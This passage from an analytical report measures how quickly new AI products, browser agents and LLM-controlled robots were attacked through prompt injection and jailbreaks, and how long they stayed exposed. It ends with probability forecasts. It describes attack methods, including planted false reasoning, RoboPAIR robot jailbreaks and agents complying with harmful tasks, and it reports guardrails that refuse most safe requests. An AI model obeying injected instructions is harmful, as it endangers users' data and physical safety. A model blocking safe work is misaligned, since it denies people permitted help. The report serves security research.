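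| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | by 20 October 2025 | unknown | none | at most 20 | at least 208 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | by 22 December 2025 | none | 0 | at least 410 |
| Claude Cowork | about 12 January 2026 | by 14 January 2026 | unknown | none | about 2 | at least 327 |
| Muse, cloud agent | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | by 20 November 2026 | none | at most 73 | at least 88 |
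| Muse, Mac app | 17 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | by 22 September 2026 | none | 4 | at least 79 |
| Dots | by 29 September 2026 | none found | none needed | none | at least 67 | at least 67 |

Eight of the 15 attack lags are upper limits, so the true median is probably below 20 days. Including the two launches without a dated attack makes little difference, since the median for all 17 launches lies between 20 and 25 days whatever the missing lag for ChatGPT agent is.

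The exposure windows are much longer. Their median is at least 514 days, with the 14 windows that are still open counted at their current length. Claude for Chrome's short window began with a pilot for only 1,000 people. The window is close to zero if measured from November 2025, when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers.

### Other dates and other thresholds

Companies often announce a feature before people can use it, which gives attackers time to prepare. Counting from the announcement instead of the release lengthens three of the lags: from 3 days to 53 for plug-ins, from at most 19 days to about seven months for images, and from at most 241 days to at most 375 for native speech. The other lags stay the same, either because the company announced and released the product together or because an earlier announcement has no firm date.

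| Starting date and success limit | Median attack lag | Attacked within a week | Effective mitigation, provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, 5% | 20 days | 6 of 15 | 2 of 17 |
| Announcement, 5% | 42 days | 5 of 15 | 2 of 17 |
| Release, 10% | 20 days | 6 of 15 | 2 of 17 |
| Release, 1% | 20 days | 6 of 15 | 1 of 17 |

If the limit for effective mitigation were raised from 5% to 10%, no more launches would qualify. Claude for Chrome's August 2025 result of 11.2% would still be too high, and no other company published an adaptive test of a product with a result between 5% and 10%.

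Under a 1% limit, computer use no longer qualifies, because it met the limit in July 2026 but exceeded it when retested in September. Claude for Chrome still qualifies, but its date moves from November 2025 to 2026, when Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08%.

The median attack lag is therefore uncertain, because a reasonable change of starting date doubles it. The number of launches attacked within a week hardly changes, and effective mitigation is rare under every rule.

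### Quiet launches

People write about products that fail, so the table is less likely to include a feature that nobody attacked or cared about. Dots is one launch with no known attack. If there were four such launches in total, the median attack lag would rise from 20 days to 42. With eight it would be 127 days, and with 16 there would be no median, because most launches would never have had a published attack.

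Products sold to businesses may have longer lags. Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale in November 2023, but the earliest attack on it in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a history of 36 attacks and studies, dates from August 2024, about nine months later. Researchers can't easily buy short-term access to software made for large companies. Consumer products are cheaper to access, although Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that he paid $200 for a month's subscription to test Operator.

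Selection probably matters less for mitigation. A company whose product held up against adaptive attackers has a good reason to publish the result, as Anthropic did. Some companies may have strong defences and say nothing, but it is hard to believe that most do.

### Harmless demonstrations

On the day Atlas came out, a researcher got it to produce words of his choosing. That counts as an attack with a lag of zero, as would emptying a user's bank account on the same day. A stricter rule would count only attacks that steal data, take a harmful action, defeat an identity check or produce forbidden content.

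This rule changes only two lags. For plug-ins, the first serious attack was the email theft of 19 May 2023, so the lag rises from 3 days to 7. For Atlas, the lag rises from zero to at most 2 days. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that a web page could get the agent to replace a user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which might take the user to a phishing site the next time they pasted. The median is still 20 days.

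But the rule does not distinguish between a serious attack in 2023 and a worse one in 2026. *The Promptware Kill Chain* divides an attack into seven possible steps, from getting instructions into the model to doing the damage. In between, an attack may persist into later sessions, receive new instructions from outside or spread to other systems. None of the three attacks from 2023 did any of these things. Of the 12 from 2024, five could persist and three could spread. The 21 attacks from 2025 and early 2026 routinely involved four or more steps, and seven of them targeted coding assistants, which can run programs and often hold passwords. The researchers chose which incidents to include, so their selection may explain part of the trend. But the trend is consistent with changes in the products, which had gained memory, accounts and the ability to run code.

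Nearly all of these attacks were demonstrations. A short attack lag therefore means that harm was possible soon after launch, but it is weak evidence that any occurred that early.

### More people looking on launch day

The median attack lag fell from 127 days for the seven launches in 2023 and 2024 to 12 days for the eight dated launches since then. One explanation is that more researchers now wait for each launch with attacks ready. When Atlas appeared, Willison wrote that he would not trust such products until researchers had given them "a very thorough beating", and several researchers started immediately. Fortune reported that Brave published its findings on AI browsers within hours of the launch, while Futurism reported that it did so two days later, so lags this short can easily be wrong by a day or two.

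The mix of products explains at least as much. The early group includes speech and video input, which attracted little research, while the later group consists mostly of agents. The lags for agents that operate a screen or browser show little trend. In order of release, starting with Claude's computer use in 2024, they were 2, 25, 42, 0 and 0 days.

Extra attention also cannot explain the long exposure windows. If anything, more reports of weaknesses should help companies fix them sooner.

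### Ordinary software has a honeymoon

All software has security flaws, so those in AI products might be normal. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. It measured the time from each release to the first publicly reported flaw with a demonstrated practical exploit. The median was 110 days, with a range of one day to more than three years.

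In 62% of the releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. Clark and colleagues called this early period a honeymoon. It surprised them, because new software has the most undiscovered bugs and attackers ought to find the easy ones first. They attributed it to the time attackers need to learn a new program. In support, they found that 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so people had missed them for at least one whole release and they were not easy bugs. Reused code made the honeymoon shorter because attackers already knew it.

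Some new versions were vulnerable to attacks that were public before the release. Windows 7 was vulnerable to several viruses written for Windows XP on the day it came out. Including such cases cuts the median to 83 days.

Many AI launches resemble the launch of Windows 7. Instructions hidden in a web page worked against Bing Chat, then against plug-ins, and later against agents that operate a screen. Attackers had little to learn for each new product because the weakness was the same and the attacks were written in ordinary sentences.

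It is less certain that AI products are attacked sooner than other software. Clark and colleagues included every release of the packages they chose, whether or not its flaws were well known, while the AI launches are mostly famous ones. Adding eight missing launches with no attack would erase the difference between 20 days and 110.

The difference is clearer in how well repairs work. In ordinary software, the time to fix a reported flaw has been steady for a decade. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives companies 120 days to act. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. AI companies took between 14 and about 256 days to close their image-link leaks, so they were not unusually slow at specific fixes.

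A fix for ordinary software usually removes the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 7% of 4,080 security fixes were incomplete. Partial fixes seem much more common in AI products, such as those for Comet's summaries and ChatGPT's image links.

Removing a whole class of flaws is slow in any software. Memory-safety errors, a common kind of programming mistake, fell from 76% of the flaws in Android in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. The decline required programming languages that prevent these errors. For prompt injection, the nearest equivalent is a design such as CaMeL, which limits what an agent can do. No major general-purpose agent is known to rely on such a design throughout.

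### Is all software being attacked sooner?

If attackers were exploiting every kind of software much faster than before, short attack lags for AI would be part of a general trend. Security companies disagree about whether this is happening. Google's security firm Mandiant estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began an average of seven days before a patch was available. Mandiant's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

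Garrity (2026) used records from his company, VulnCheck, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* and got a mixed result. Lbath and colleagues used the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and found no trend.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| Garrity | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
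| Garrity | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from publication to listing as exploited, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |

These results can all be correct. Mandiant reports a mean, so a few flaws that attackers exploited long before a patch can pull it below zero. Garrity's median includes flaws that attackers began exploiting years after publication, and Lbath and colleagues leave those out. Mandiant's mean had dropped to 5 days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI did not cause most of the decline.

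All four measures cover attacks by criminals and spies, while the timings for the AI launches come from researchers' demonstrations. The comparison is therefore weak evidence, but the public records do not show a general collapse in security that would explain the AI results. Criminals also attack AI products, and Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, out of 495 in all software.

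### Forty times longer for one kind of request

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. A table that records only whether a system can be jailbroken would therefore show no progress.

But the effort required to get past safeguards rose between two leading models that AISI compared, which were released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests related to biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. That is still less than a day's work for a professional, but AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

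In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Since the model was the same, its general intelligence cannot explain the difference. The company had put extra work into protecting against biological misuse, including classifiers that screen the conversation for it. Jailbreak times also varied across recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours.

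AISI checked whether more capable models were harder to attack. It compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition. The correlation was very weak, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable on BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection (r = 0.64). This may be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions.

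The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of models, and Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It also concerns typed jailbreaks, not images, speech or agents. Even so, it is good evidence that a company can make attacks much slower within months if it picks a narrow target and spends money on it. Anthropic's browser agent improved similarly in 2025.

Biological misuse is probably one of the easier risks to guard against, despite the stakes. Few people have innocent reasons to ask for the help a filter would block, so the filter can be strict without annoying many customers. An email agent can't be filtered as strictly, because acting on what emails contain is part of its job.

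### Safety training that does not carry over

The best-documented cause of the gap is that a model may refuse a request in one form but comply with it in another, as Gong and colleagues showed for images in 2023.

The same thing happens when a model gains the ability to act. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chatbot. As a browser agent, it complied with 74% when asked directly and 100% when researchers combined several attacks. In a second experiment, a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model had refused them all in conversation.

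Researchers traced part of this to how developers build agents. Three design choices made agents more compliant: putting the user's goal in the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's instructions; having the agent choose one action at a time; and giving it a running record of what had happened. None of these choices changes the model's training, which suggests that refusals depend quite closely on the situations in which the model learned to refuse.

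Speech is a partial exception. In OpenAI's tests with clean recordings, GPT-4o handled spoken requests almost as safely as typed ones, so refusals can carry over to a new modality, at least when a company has trained and tested for it. The failure of refusals to carry over also mainly explains jailbreaks, because an injected instruction may be an ordinary request that the model would not refuse even in text.

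### Role confusion

The central question in prompt injection is how a model decides who is speaking. Labels in its input mark which parts come from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Models rely on the style of the text more than on these labels, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces this to how models represent text internally.

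They first needed a way to measure which source a model attributes text to. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal numbers. Because the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on those numbers.

They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's words, so the false label made no difference. Imitating other sources also worked. In one model, text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output registered as 88% user and 9% tool.

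This matters because a model relies on its own reasoning. The researchers wrote false reasoning in a model's usual style and inserted it into requests and web pages. Six models that had complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, even under standard jailbreaks, complied with between 17% and more than 80% when the false reasoning was added. In a test with agents, a web page contained an injection meant to make the agent upload a file of passwords. Ordinary injections nearly always failed on all but one model, but adding false reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

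Two further experiments show that success depended on style. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the plausibility of the argument made little difference. The rewording that cut the success rate from 61% to 10% kept the argument and removed only the characteristic style.

The result also holds for more ordinary injections. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data from agents, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

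Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise familiar attacks. A model trained this way can score very well until someone changes the wording. Opus 5's coding results fit that account, since the retrained Shade attacker did far better than the old one on the same scenarios. But other explanations are possible, and Ye and colleagues did not test Opus 5 and studied only text. A model may well confuse sources in the same way when it reads words in a screenshot or hears them in a recording, but nobody has yet shown this with their method.

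The gap may recur because each new modality brings in more text from strangers, and the label on that text gives weak protection.

### Testing without real attackers

Before a launch, a company has only the attacks its own testers think of. OpenAI's monitor for Operator improved sharply within a day of a testing session that produced new examples. Real attackers would presumably supply more, but not until the product is public.

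Lack of data does not explain every case, though. Perplexity had working attacks on Comet three months before launch and still released it with a very similar flaw. OpenAI tested image input for six months but reported no test of planted instructions, although Greshake and colleagues had already published such attacks through web pages. OpenAI was missing a question to test, and more users would not necessarily have raised it.

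Atlas is harder to interpret. Willison quoted OpenAI's security chief as saying the company had done "extensive red-teaming" before the launch. Yet OpenAI's own automated testing later found the new class of attacks that prompted December's update, as CyberScoop also reported. OpenAI could find those attacks without waiting for criminals to use them, but it needed a better search and perhaps more time.

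Davies offers a reason why testing never quite catches up with attacks. Over two years, his team responded to every improvement in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so a test before launch shows only how well a system resists the attacks available at the time.

### Competition to launch

Comet, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome and Atlas all launched within 104 days in 2025. That looks like a race, which would give companies a reason to release products before fixing them. Comet's launch with a weakness its maker knew about and Meta's hurried repair of Muse just before release both fit this explanation.

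The evidence that competition caused the gap is circumstantial. Several companies may have launched browser agents together because models had only just become good enough to run them. Companies have also held products back. OpenAI waited more than four months between announcing native speech and releasing it widely, and Anthropic began with 1,000 users. Proof would require internal records of a company dropping or postponing a particular defence to meet a rival's date, and the public accounts of these launches contain none. Competition probably contributes to the gap, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

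### Disclosure policies that exclude jailbreaks

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% gave researchers no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI risks.

Of the 11 companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it. Companies gave several reasons for excluding some kinds of reports. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". OpenAI wrote that some problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded problems that testers could not reproduce consistently.

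These reasons have some merit. A bug bounty works best when an engineer can confirm a flaw, repair it and close the report, and paying for every new wording that gets past a model could become too expensive. Some companies also accept such reports through other channels. Google has a separate one for abuse risks, and Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks.

Still, exclusion gives researchers less reason to warn the company privately and more reason to post the attack online, because they get no reward and no promise of a reply. If they post it, the company loses its head start on a repair. Classifying a real flaw as something else can also hide it, as when OpenAI called the image-link leak a feature in 2023.

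Companies' policies for reporting flaws have improved, but late. Seven companies updated their policies to cover AI in 2023, when plug-ins and image input came out, and at least 20 did in 2024. Only 8% of companies that build models had no way to report a flaw, so most of the products with long exposure windows came from companies that accepted some kind of report. Most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, yet it remains the least solved problem in agents. Better policies would probably bring specific fixes sooner, but even a company that receives every report still has to know how to fix the whole class of flaws.

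## Forecasting the growth of the attack surface

People who say AI's attack surface is growing may mean that attackers will soon break the next new feature, that the feature will stay open to attack for a long time, or that outsiders are gaining more ways to influence AI systems overall. One of these forecasts can be right while another is wrong. For example, Wardle published an attack on Muse's Mac app four days after its release, but Meta fixed the app within a day. An attack on ChatGPT's image input also appeared early, and more than three years later no published test shows that the feature is secure.

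### The chance of an attack within 30 days

Of the 17 launches since May 2023 with usable release dates, nine had a published attack within 30 days: plug-ins, image input, Claude computer use, Operator, Claude for Chrome, Sora 2, Atlas, Cowork and Muse's Mac app. The first published attack on Comet came after 42 days, and Dots has no known attack. For the other six, the first attack has either no known date or only a latest possible one. The number with a published attack within 30 days is therefore between 9 and 15.

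A plain proportion is a poor forecast when the sample is small. Five attacks in five launches would give a probability of 100% for the sixth, which nobody should believe. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. After s successes in n trials, it puts the probability of another success at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts with every underlying attack rate p between 0 and 1 equally likely. A rate of p produces five attacks in five launches with probability p⁵, so observing that record shifts weight toward higher rates. The forecast is the average of p under the new weights, which is the integral of p⁶ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p⁵ over the same range, or (1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7, about 0.86.

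If the true rate p were 0.55, five out of five would happen only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is about 0.55.

It is easy to find five real agents that all had a published attack within 25 days of launch: Claude computer use, Operator, Claude for Chrome, Atlas and Cowork, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. But this group leaves out ChatGPT agent, whose first attack has no firm date, and Dots. Choosing the cases after seeing the results makes the rule's answer too high.

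Even if the five launches had been chosen fairly, they would provide less evidence than five independent trials. Laplace's rule assumes that the launches are independent given the underlying rate, but Anthropic built three of these products and OpenAI built two, in each case on related models with similar safety training. The attackers also overlap, since Rehberger attacked plug-ins, image input, Claude computer use and Operator. If products from the same company were exact copies for this purpose, the five launches would amount to two trials. Laplace's rule would then give 3/4, and the lower bound would fall from 0.55 to 0.22. The effective number of trials is presumably between two and five.

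Dependence also means that the trend could change abruptly. A training method that made one company's models much harder to hijack would probably protect all its later products, so even a long record of past attacks would be a poor basis for predicting attacks on them.

The full set of 17 launches gives a wider and more honest range.

| Launches counted | Attacked within 30 days | Laplace's rule |
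|---|---|---|
| Five agents chosen afterwards | 5 of 5 | 0.86 |
| All launches | 9 to 15 of 17 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Launches since January 2025 | 6 to 8 of 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 |

Thirteen of the 17 launches came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the dependence problem remains. The range also applies better to a well-known consumer agent than to a feature that attracts few researchers, such as speech or video input.

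### How long a new product stays exposed

Only two of the 17 launches have reached effective mitigation, both provisionally. Claude for Chrome took about 90 days and Claude computer use took about 630, an average of 360 days. A forecast based only on these two cases would predict that every new product will be secure in less than two years.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps the unfinished cases in. Each product counts for as long as anyone has been able to observe it. At every date when a product becomes secure, the forecaster divides the number that remain exposed by the number still under observation just before that date. Multiplying these fractions gives the share still exposed:

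S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of products still exposed and under observation at each date, and d is the number that become secure.

Both Muse products and Dots came out less than 90 days before 5 December 2026, so they drop out before the first calculation, leaving 14 products. One of these becomes secure, which leaves 13/14 unsecured. By day 630, five more products have dropped out because Sora 2 closed and Cowork, Atlas, ChatGPT agent and Comet are not yet that old. One of the remaining eight becomes secure, which leaves 7/8 unsecured.

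| Days since release | Exposed and under observation | Become secure | Fraction left exposed | Share still exposed | Share if unfinished cases are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 93% | 50% |
| 630 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 81% | 0% |

Dropping the unfinished cases changes the share still exposed after 630 days from 81% to zero. When they are included, the median exposure window cannot be estimated because the share still exposed never falls to 50%.

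The 81% estimate is still very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 42% to 95%, and it doesn't account for dependence between products. If somebody finds that injections returned to Claude computer use before its waiting period ends in January 2027, the estimate goes back up to 93%. The method also assumes that products drop out for reasons unrelated to their security. That is reasonable for products that drop out only because they are young, and probably for Sora 2, which OpenAI closed while computing power was short.

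The average also hides a large difference between companies. By the same calculation, 38% (3/4 × 1/2) of Anthropic's four launches would still be exposed after 630 days, compared with 100% of the 13 launches from other companies. Part of this difference reflects which companies publish test results, but a buyer who wants evidence before connecting an inbox lacks it whether a company hasn't secured its product or hasn't published its results.

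### What to count

An attack surface includes every point where an outsider can influence a system and everything the system can then do, and no single number measures both.

The simplest measure of the attack surface is the number of input channels. A model might have five: typed text, images, speech, video and tool results. But some attacks, such as FigStep, split a harmful request between two channels. The number of pairs among n channels is n(n − 1)/2, so adding a sixth channel raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15, a 50% increase, while the number of channels grows by only 20%. Counting pairs helps show what testers have to cover, but many pairs may allow no new attacks.

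Connected tools are easier to count over time. The Model Context Protocol has an official public registry, and *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted every server in it twice, 39 days apart. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) also took a full count in August. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) searched much more widely in November, collecting addresses from package registries, security certificates, directories and users' configuration files.

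| Date | What the researchers counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 16,548 | Afsar |
| August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 21,643 | Kraishan |
| 22 August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 24,135 | Afsar |
| November 2026 | Possible addresses of remote servers | 332,130 | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| 12 November 2026 | Addresses that answered and listed what they offered | 101,363 | Pouryousef and colleagues |

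The definition changed, so the November figures do not mean that the number of servers quadrupled in under three months. Private directories differ just as widely. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists a Tencent directory with 1,088 servers and a Baidu one with 45,340.

The registry grew by about 195 servers a day. At that pace, it would have held about 45,000 servers by 5 December, or about 67,000 if it had kept growing by the same percentage. Afsar warns that two counts cannot establish a trend, and these two projections from the same counts differ by about 22,000 servers.

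Many listed servers are also useless to an attacker. When Afsar tried to start a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's own computer, 48.8% worked, 37.5% failed to start and 13.3% needed credentials. On the other hand, Pouryousef and colleagues could not inspect 159,724 addresses that required a login, and these may well include the servers with the most valuable data.

Permissions matter more than the number of tools, because a server that can send money adds far more risk than one that reports the weather. Nobody appears to publish a dated count of the permissions people have given agents. The tools' own labels don't help much, since Afsar found that 58.8% of tools had no label showing whether they only read data or could also change or delete it.

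There is unusually good data on how many people Meta's Muse has reached, although the figures depend on how a user is defined. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half of its launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, citing internal data from some weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week. Mark Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of those who set it up use it daily (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). People commonly connect it to their email and calendars, and it can make purchases through a service linked to users' bank accounts.

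The number of weekly users is the better measure of how many people might encounter a malicious web page while using Muse. The number of accounts may be a better measure of how much stored data is at risk, because an unused account can still have permission to read an inbox.

### Why harm may not grow with the number of openings

Doubling the number of public tool servers does not necessarily double the harm, partly because attackers have limited time and choose the easiest or most profitable target. An attacker who can already break into ten suitable servers gains little from an eleventh.

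Suspected weaknesses also far outnumber confirmed ones. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and flagged 11.1% for at least one serious weakness. A manual check of a sample lowered the estimate to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,090 servers. These were patterns in code, and Kraishan did not test whether anyone could exploit them. The dataset in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) contains only 24 validated vulnerabilities. That number is surely too low, because confirming a flaw takes work and the field is young, but the gap is too wide to treat every suspected weakness as an expected theft.

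Openings for attack also share causes. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 remote servers and found that the internet company Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of those the researchers could reach. A flaw at Cloudflare could expose most of them at once, and a better default setting there could protect as many. Total harm would then depend much more on a few large events than on the number of servers.

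Suppose a million people use an agent, and each agent receives ten malicious messages a year, of which 0.1% succeed. That produces 10,000 hijacked agents a year. If the number of users rises tenfold while the success rate falls to 0.01%, each user is much safer, but the total is still 10,000. If agents have also gained access to bank accounts, losses will have grown.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of openings. One more tool can be enough to complete the "lethal trifecta" and make data theft possible, and an existing tool can become dangerous without adding to the count. Of the servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing their identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registry name. The protocol doesn't notify existing users of such a move. Most of these changes are probably innocent,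 but a count of servers would miss the malicious ones.

A forecaster could instead count the kinds of attack that have no published defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to develop. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a false memory planted one week and used the next. The counts are uncertain because one person did all the sorting and companies may have unpublished defences. Even so, a drop in undefended combinations would be better news than a drop in the number of servers.

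### Robots driven by general models

Robots are a good test for these methods because general models are only now starting to control them outside laboratories. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the models that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movement. One component converts the images into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a third component produces commands for the motors. Many of these models also receive information about the robot's own body, such as the position of its joints, which would be a sixth input channel for a model that already has five.

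A robot that runs on a language model inherits the model's known weaknesses, including its vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Li and colleagues point out that a robot also leaves less room for error. A filter can delete a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, but it cannot undo a collision. A safety check that takes a second may come too late, and a small mistake early in a task can disrupt every later movement. Li and colleagues also note that safety benchmarks have not kept up with the models' abilities.

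The main attack on such robots came well before their wide release. In October 2024, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran et al.) presented RoboPAIR, an automated method in which one language model writes requests to a robot and revises them for up to ten rounds. A second model judges how harmful the robot's response is. A third checks that the robot could carry out the response, because jailbreaks designed for chatbots tended to produce essays, or commands the robot did not support.

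Robey and colleagues tested a jailbreak attack on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and the Unitree Go2, a robot dog already on sale. The attack often succeeded on every harmful task, including tasks that involved hitting or spying on people. They described the Go2 result as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot in use. They warned the manufacturers before publishing.

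A later survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), argues that such attacks require a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target. That is true of methods that use a model's internals, but the attack on the Go2 is a counterexample, since Robey and colleagues could reach its language model only by voice.

### Guardrails that block harmless requests

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails, separate programs that check a robot's instructions, plans or actions. The comparison used a simulated household, 300 dangerous requests, five kinds of jailbreak and 300 safe tasks. The table shows four of the guardrails with GPT-4o as the planner. Llama Guard and EMBGuard checked the written plan.

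| Guardrail | Attacks that caused the harm | Safe requests blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | none | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe came close to the 5% limit for effective mitigation, but it rejected nine in ten safe requests, which would make a robot useless, and made safe tasks take more than four times as long. Llama Guard and EMBGuard missed more attacks when given the robot's camera image as well as the text, perhaps because most of what a household camera records is harmless.

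These results probably overstate how well the guardrails work, because Wang and colleagues designed their attacks to fool the robot's planner, and nobody redesigned them to get past each guardrail. The experiments were also all simulated, so they cannot show how well a physical robot would carry out the harmful plans.

In November, Google reported a much better result on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, its new test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). This is a large improvement against prepared attacks, but it does not establish effective mitigation, because the attacks did not adapt to the model and the score is for Argon, not the robot model that Google released the same day.

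### Where the robots were in November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the robot model of that name on 10 November, and Google made it available only to its robotics partners. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot sorted car parts with 96% success, though 凤凰网 notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts. If Google later opens such a model to everyone, it will have had more than two years' warning from RoboPAIR.

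The research firm Counterpoint estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Estimates for the first half of the year vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, along with an industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000. A shipment forecast therefore has to name the firm whose count it uses.

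Shipments are also a poor measure of how many robots a general model controls. In Counterpoint's data, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and education, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics (杨, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, 2026). The home robot NEO is on sale for $20,000, but a person wearing a VR headset operates it remotely, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). For a robot like that, the remote connection and the operator are the obvious targets.

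The first attack on a particular robot may take months, longer than earlier launches would suggest, even if the weakness is well known. A robot that costs $20,000, or that only industrial partners can obtain, will attract fewer testers than a consumer agent. There is less reason to expect a short exposure window, because the guardrails tested so far either let too many attacks through or make the robot useless.

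### Four forecasts

These probabilities start from the calculations above and include some judgement.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The next new consumer agent from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI has a published attack within 30 days of release | 30 days after a launch between 6 December 2026 and 30 June 2027 | 65% |
| A company other than Anthropic achieves effective mitigation for one of its products | Test published between 6 December 2026 and 30 June 2027, waiting period over by 31 December 2027 | 25% |
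| The official Model Context Protocol registry contains at least 60,000 servers | 30 June 2027 | 80% |
| Someone publicly demonstrates a jailbreak or prompt injection on a robot that is on sale and that a vision-language-action model controls | 31 December 2027 | 75% |

The consumer agent must be released as a separately named product that anyone can use or subscribe to, so a new model inside an existing product does not count. The attack must leak private data or make the product act against the user's wishes, and it must have a firm publication date. If none of the four companies launches such a product by 30 June, the forecast is void. The 65% estimate is near the middle of the range from launches since January 2025.

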